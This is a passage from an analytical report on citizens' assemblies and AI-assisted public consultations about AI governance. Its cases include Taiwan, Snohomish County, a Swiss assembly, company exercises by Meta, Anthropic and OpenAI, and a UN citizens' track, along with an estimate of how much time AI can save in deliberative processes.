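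Taiwan also had most of the people and equipment in place. The university team that ran the event had already held two national deliberative polls with Stanford, one on cutting carbon emissions and one on responsible AI. The software had been used in other countries for years. The government owned a text-message service that could reach random citizens, and in December 2023 the ministry had opened a centre for evaluating AI systems, so it could ask the companies to submit their models for evaluation. The ministry's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI* reports that Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement to do so at the April meeting.

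No similar country tried the same thing without Taiwan's background, so nobody can say exactly how many months that background saved. A government starting from nothing would have had to find an operator, license software, work out how to draw a sample and persuade officials that the exercise was worthwhile. DemocracyNext's four months would be an optimistic estimate of the time needed for all that. Taiwan's 46 days are therefore mainly evidence of how fast a prepared country can act.

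Taiwan's arrangements were also less permanent than they looked. At the April meeting, Tang said the aim was to hold such assemblies at least twice a year. But Tang left office the next month when a new government took over, and Tang's successor was not bound by that aim.

### Consultations that AI helped to read

Several American governments have used AI to read statements that large numbers of residents write or vote on. These are open consultations, not mini-publics. They avoid the slowest parts of preparing a mini-public but add the task of making sense of thousands of replies.

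California's platform, Engaged California, borrowed from Taiwan's example. In February 2025, about seven weeks after the Los Angeles fires began, the state opened it to people affected by them. It could open that soon because officials had been building it before the fires. Weinberg argues that complicated questions, such as how to rebuild after a fire, require detailed sorting of written comments, and that only AI can do this on a large scale. He doesn't say how much time AI saved.

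He reports that AI helped officials in Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long written responses on a bitterly contested land-use question, and says this would once have been impossible for a city government. That seems exaggerated. If a member of staff needs five minutes to read and classify a response, 4,000 responses take 333 hours, or about two weeks for a team of four. A city that cared enough could have managed it. AI more plausibly made the work cheaper, so that a city can ask for long answers without paying somebody two months' salary to read them.

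Relative to population, the largest of these exercises was in Bowling Green, Kentucky. For about a month in early 2025, local officials used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, equal to about a tenth of the city's population. They submitted roughly 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, and a Google language model summarised the results. A team could not have compared that many votes by reading them, but ordinary statistical software could have counted them. The local government used the findings in its long-range plan.

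More than half of the ideas won at least 80% agreement, which pleased people who had assumed that their neighbours disagreed about everything. But residents could approve of more restaurants, better roads and a new hospital wing without choosing between them. The exercise left out the decisions that an assembly spends its weekends on, such as what to build first and who pays for it, and the planners still have to make them.

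AI saved weeks of reading in all three places. Neither the Fort Collins responses nor the Bowling Green votes committed a council to anything, so the time from consultation to decision still depends on budgets and council votes.

### How much time AI can save

A simple formula makes the limit exact. Divide the time a process takes into *H*, the months that AI cannot shorten, and *A*, the months that it can. If AI does its part *k* times as fast, the new total is

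*T*′ = *H* + *A*/*k*

Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

Suppose a contested decision takes 48 months from the first promise to the final vote, with 12 months spent on analysis and drafting (*A*) and 36 on everything else (*H*). If AI does the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the total is 36 + 12/10 = 37.2 months. If it does them a thousand times as fast, the total is just over 36 months, and no AI can bring it below 36. Going from ten times to a thousand times as fast saves about five weeks.

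Twelve months is probably generous, since meetings took only 8 months on average in past assemblies. Enríquez and colleagues, who argue against compressing deliberation, would count the sessions themselves in *H*. The formula assumes that the phases run one after another. If organizers draft a briefing while the lottery is under way, the drafting does not belong in *A*, because finishing it early doesn't let anything else happen sooner.

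The result changes much more if AI can speed up negotiation. Suppose the parties spend 12 of the 36 fixed months bargaining over the mandate and the final bill. AI might draft compromise texts, estimate what each would cost, or find out in confidence which concessions each side could accept. If it doubles the pace of bargaining, the total becomes 24 + 12/2 + 12/10 = 31.2 months. The last column of the table gives the chance of finishing before the decisive period for AI begins, assuming a 20% chance that it begins in any given year.

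| What AI speeds up | Months | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 41% |
| Analysis and drafting, tenfold | 37.2 | 50% |
| The same, and negotiation twofold | 31.2 | 56% |
| The same, and negotiation tenfold | 26.4 | 61% |
| Analysis and drafting tenfold, but negotiation takes 15 months instead of 12 | 40.2 | 47% |

The last row is there because AI may also help people who want to delay. A party that opposes a bill can use AI to write hundreds of plausible amendments or a long legal challenge, and somebody has to answer them. Better drafting also does little to win over opponents who object to the proposal itself, as many French senators did to assisted dying.

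The Habermas Machine experiments give some reason to hope for the middle rows, because groups of strangers moved closer together after an AI wrote statements for them. But these strangers had nothing to lose by agreeing, while party leaders often gain by waiting for an election they expect to win. Until AI has helped to settle a few real political bargains, 37 months is a safer planning figure than 26.

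Building a body in advance directly reduces *H*. If a standing assembly eliminated all 14 months before the first meeting, the total in the example would fall from 48 months to 34 without any AI, which is more than infinitely fast drafting would save.

### Staff, contracts and audits

Faster analysis saves even a modest amount of time only if a government can use the tools. Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026, argues that most governments cannot. In his view, the technology for large consultations already exists, and the obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Public bodies lack staff who understand AI, rules for buying it, and the capacity to audit it.

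In the failure he describes, an office with few technical staff writes a loose specification, and the supplier interprets it in its own favour. The contract's accountability terms are unenforceable, and the office either gives up its right to inspect the algorithm or never exercises that right. International monitors have norms for voting technology, but there is no recognised standard for software that summarises what citizens said.

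Errors can then go unnoticed. In one of Weinberg's invented examples, a state receives 15,000 responses about health care in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many of the Spanish responses concern undocumented residents, but the software files them under "access and affordability". It also summarises a real split over rural clinics and urban hospitals as agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Nobody has time to check the summary against all the responses. Weinberg would have organisers show each group how the software classified its contributions, and let the group correct the summary before it goes to officials.

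One of his real examples should not count as evidence. He writes that the UK government used AI to process responses from more than 100,000 people before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and that the results contributed to the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that governments signed there. The public record does not support this. The government's published preparations consisted mainly of meetings with officials, companies, academics and learned societies, along with questions on social media. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that it had sidelined the people most affected by AI, which they would have been unlikely to do after a consultation of 100,000 people.

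The diagnosis does not depend on that example, but it is an informed argument, and Weinberg has no data on how many months of delay a missing auditor or a failed tender causes. Coalition talks and parliamentary votes held up past assemblies far longer than any shortage of staff, which suggests that capacity is not the main obstacle. It is more accurate to say that capacity limits the use of AI within the process, while politicians largely decide how long the process takes.

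His safeguards also take time. Adding a term *C* for checking gives *T*′ = *H* + *A*/*k* + *C*. If the tender, the audit and the citizens' review of the summary add four months to the example, the total rises from 37.2 to 41.2 months. If they add more than 10.8 months, the process takes longer than it would have without AI. An official in a hurry will be tempted to skip the checks, particularly for a consultation about AI that an AI company has offered to run for free.

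A government can do much of this checking before it has a question to ask. It can test a summarising tool on old consultations that people have already coded by hand, sign a contract that lets any department use an approved operator, and train a few auditors. Most of *C* then falls outside the period when speed matters. This work costs far less than a national assembly, and it is as necessary for Landemore's fast consultation as for a slow assembly.

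## What citizens have said about AI and who acted on it

Governments have rarely asked citizens chosen by lottery about AI itself. Taiwan did so in its 2024 online poll. Two longer assemblies have met since, one for a county government in the United States and one at a Swiss university. AI companies have consulted many more people, though mostly by questioning them individually.

### How a county should use AI

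Snohomish County, just north of Seattle, has more than 800,000 residents. In summer 2025, local journalists used public records to show that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council then passed a resolution supporting a citizens' assembly, which the nonprofit Civic Genius ran over three weekends in May and June 2026. Members considered how the county government should use AI, if at all, and presented their report on 8 July.

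Civic Genius posted 15,000 invitations. It also hand-delivered about 250 to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Sources disagree on how many people took part. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40, but local reporters who followed the sessions count 29 (KNKX, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026; Sanford, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, 2026). If 40 people started and 29 finished, more than a quarter dropped out, and those who stayed may have cared more about AI than those who left.

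Some members arrived not knowing what a large language model was, while others worked with AI every day. They heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but the county executive kept county staff away to protect the assembly's independence. This was a loss, because members found out that the county already used licence-plate cameras, Microsoft Copilot and a tool that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers, but they could not question the people who work with these tools.

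They still seem to have coped well with the subject. One speaker, the entrepreneur Al Hleileh, told Mehr Demokratie that they asked more searching questions than he usually hears from people in government technology. They asked whether a system could be wrong about a particular person, and what happens to residents' data when someone buys the supplier. The politicians they were advising may not have been better informed. Council member Jared Mead told Sanford that most elected officials, himself included, have little idea how government is using AI.

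On the last day members voted anonymously on more than 50 recommendations and passed 35, each with at least 80% support. They wanted people to make all final decisions and staff to disclose when AI has helped to answer an email. They also wanted residents to know whenever they are dealing with a machine, and to have legal recourse if the county leaks their data. The most ambitious recommendation was a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each AI system by risk and decide how to audit it. One member argued for the board by saying that AI would raise new issues after the assembly ended.

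A recommendation that the county use AI to help employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, won 79% of the vote but needed 80% to pass. If 29 people voted, 23 supported it and one more vote would have carried it. A high threshold protects an assembly from claims that it ignored a minority, but here it let about six people keep the group from taking a position on the most divisive subject it discussed. The final report lists the proposals that won between 50% and 80%, so the council can see how close this one came.

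Members also debated how many errors to tolerate. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and others wanted a limit nearer 5%. Neither figure means much unless it is compared with how often people get the same work wrong. If staff who sort residents' complaints by hand misfile 20% of them, software that misfiles 10% is an improvement, even though it would fail the stricter test. An error about a park's opening hours also matters less than one about a heart attack. County employees could have told the members how often people make these mistakes.

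The organisers also limited what members could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, who works at a primary school, complained to KNKX that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental cost of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on it in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to append them to the report. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, said they had to concentrate on what the county controls. That is a fair reason, but it means an assembly with a local mandate will hardly discuss how companies build AI.

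The council had promised to receive the recommendations formally, and it did. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of the assembly in mid-July. Mead expects to pass some of the recommendations but not all, and said he would be disappointed if the council just filed them away. As far as the record shows, the council has not yet turned any of them into law, though five months is not long by the standards of past assemblies.

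### Twenty proposals from French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss assembly had a much broader task. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva brought together 40 people for four days in November 2025. The organisers asked members to choose the most important issues AI raises and to write proposals about them for politicians and for society.

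The organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses. They received 734 replies, and 177 of the respondents were willing to give up two weekends. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. A weighted lottery partly corrected both differences, reducing the share of university graduates from 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the assembly. The questionnaire also asked how people felt about AI, but the organisers give no sign of having used the answers to balance the assembly.

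Members settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human work from AI output, and responsible use. Their 20 proposals include a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI systems, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They wanted a label that certifies human creative work, and more money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts, so that people keep meeting one another. Overall, they thought that AI should not make decisions in people's place, and that it might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

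One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL among the recipients. EPFL's own AI centre organised the event, and an EPFL professor, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. Universities that consult the public about AI have a stake in the outcome, though a smaller one than AI companies have. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have supported research funding anyway. In the earlier survey, 57% trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies such as Google and OpenAI.

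The 39 members who answered an exit survey viewed AI more favourably on average than before. There was no control group, so the change could partly reflect who spoke to them or that fortnight's news.

Two members of the Swiss parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but no public authority had commissioned it. Unlike the Snohomish members, its members had no council that was obliged to listen to them. The organisers' final report of February 2026 records no official reply and calls the proposals a "working basis" for later debate.

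### What the weekends added

The two groups had different speakers and different tasks, but both wanted independent audits, a permanent body to oversee AI, and humans to keep control of decisions. As with the Texas electricity polls, this agreement makes it less likely that one persuasive speaker was responsible for their views.

Much of this agreement probably existed beforehand. In the Swiss survey, 90% of respondents already thought that AI systems should always make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, which is also one of the main recommendations from Snohomish. As with Taiwan's poll, an ordinary survey would have found this agreement. The sessions added more when members had to turn a worry into a rule. Half of the Swiss respondents doubted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, and the assembly went further by proposing how to pay for retraining, through a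 levy on providers and a share of the money held by Swiss trade unions and umbrella organisations. It is unclear whether a levy could work, because somebody would have to prove that a particular company's software had caused a particular loss.

### What AI companies asked the public

Most company exercises have collected the answer each person gives alone, without the briefing and discussion that deliberation requires, as the table shows.

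| Exercise | Participants | Contact between participants | Known effect on a product or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 in four countries | Small-group discussion | None traced to the forum |
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Votes on one another's statements | A test model, later one principle for Claude |
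| OpenAI, collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | None | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic, AI-run interviews, 2025 | About 81,000 Claude users | None | None known |

Meta's Community Forums were the most deliberative, because Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran them as deliberative polls. The first large forum, in December 2022, involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries but was about bullying in virtual reality. The 2023 forum was about chatbots, and most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know. Meta's assistant later gained a memory, but so did its competitors', so the forum was probably not the reason. In a third forum, in 2024, nearly 900 people in five other countries discussed AI agents.

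In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to let members of the public draft a constitution for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how participants used Polis to propose 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The nonprofit removed hateful, off-topic, duplicate or technically infeasible statements, which left 275. The researchers then merged similar statements, kept those with enough support in both opinion groups that Polis found, and reworded them for training.

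Each of these steps required a judgement, and Anthropic is unusually open about the judgements it made. Only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI could take part, because others had submitted confused statements in a pilot. An assembly would have taught those people about the subject instead of turning them away. The consensus rule also removed the hardest question, which was whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights or the reverse. Participants disagreed, so neither statement reached the constitution. The invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", presupposed that Anthropic would build a chatbot.

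About half of the resulting constitution overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The two were equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less stereotyping on all nine social traits in a standard test. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) later presented this work. Anthropic did not release the public's model, but when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research about respecting disability rights. This was a small effect on a widely used product, and Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

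### From rankings to the Model Spec

OpenAI began with its Democratic Inputs programme, which in 2023 gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The company said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. One team developed generative social choice, the method that finds a statement for every sizeable group. Another team included vTaiwan. In its *Recursive Public*, 307 of 389 statements about the general agenda for AI won at least 70% agreement. When a group of young people proposed 51 statements about how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only two reached that level. People agree more readily that safety and fairness matter than on whose idea of fairness a model should follow.

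The programme's successor had a more direct effect. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people each saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to every one. Researchers compared the rankings with those of an AI model that applied OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed amendments to the Model Spec. After internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

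The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings might match people's regardless of what was in the Model Spec. Participants also never saw the document or the amendments made on their behalf. They judged each answer separately, without considering, for example, how a permissive rule on political content might help someone run a mass persuasion campaign. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and says that larger changes would need more deliberation. It was also less willing to change the top-level rules, which users and developers cannot override.

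OpenAI's survey changed the company's rules more visibly than Meta's forums changed Meta's, even though the survey's participants never discussed anything. This is probably because OpenAI's own researchers ran the survey and turned its results into edits that colleagues could accept or refuse. A forum's conclusions are harder to use because someone has to work out what they imply for a product. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. But ranking chatbot answers gives participants very limited control, since the company chooses the prompts and decides which results to follow.

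The largest exercise was also the least deliberative. In December 2025 an AI interviewer asked Claude users how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what they feared it might do. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that people in 159 countries answered in 70 languages. This shows that the first stage of Landemore's plan is technically feasible. But all the participants already used Claude, and nobody asked them to approve or reject anything. In a separate survey, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Better interviews would not resolve this distrust, because the company would still make the decision.

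### A place for citizens at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI campaign published its white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Its main proposal is for governments to create "docking points", which are set places in international negotiations where officials would have to hear and consider what citizens' groups have concluded. The campaign also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and for staff who would connect them to global meetings, and asks organisers to share briefing materials.

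A docking point could be as weak as a five-minute speech by an assembly member before the ministers speak, or strong enough to require the chairs to publish a reply to each recommendation before the next meeting. The 2021 Global Assembly had no effect on the UN climate talks, which suggests that taking part achieves little unless someone has to respond to the recommendations. The white paper's claim that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock" is therefore too strong.

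The Dialogue drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the main themes in the official summary were unequal access to AI, skills and infrastructure; human rights; the protection of children; and cooperation between governments and other groups. CADE's account does not mention citizens' assemblies or docking points. The summary's support for "multistakeholder engagement" may help the campaign, but in UN usage the phrase normally refers to companies, charities and universities, not to people chosen by lottery.

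There is no sign that the Dialogue accepted the proposal, though the campaign did get some access. It made a written submission before the meeting, and Connected by Data's *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (2026) records an event at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. In September the campaign began designing a toolkit for local assemblies. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, so its organisers will have to invite such assemblies soon if they want to hear from them.

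### Small questions from powerful hosts

No citizens' body appears to have had binding authority over any decision about frontier AI, such as whether to train a more capable model, what tests it must pass, or when to release it. OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec come closest to public influence on a leading developer, and the company made the final decision on each. Taiwan's ministry could ask Meta and OpenAI to submit their models for evaluation but could not require it.

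No one has asked such a body mainly about the long-term future, either. Snohomish County asked about its own offices, Taiwan asked about misleading content, and the companies asked mostly about how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic's interviewer did invite people to talk about their hopes and fears, but expressing a fear in an interview is different from reaching a considered judgement about what to do.

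The members of the Swiss assembly could have chosen loss of control of AI as one of their five issues, but they did not. It appears only in the preamble, where they ask for limits on how far AI systems can act on their own. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and preventing dangerous AI was among the top three priorities for Swiss policy. Members may have thought Switzerland could do little about the problem, or the speakers, who concentrated on data, national independence and regulation, may have drawn their attention to other issues.

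This pattern exists because public authorities ask about what they control, and a county controls its own software but not the training of new models. The companies that control that training have asked the public about much smaller matters. A developer could ask an assembly what evidence of safety the developer should require before letting AI systems run most of its research, and promise to publish its reasons if it disagreed with the answer. This would be the first time a developer had asked citizens such a major question and given them time to think about it, though their answer would not bind the company.
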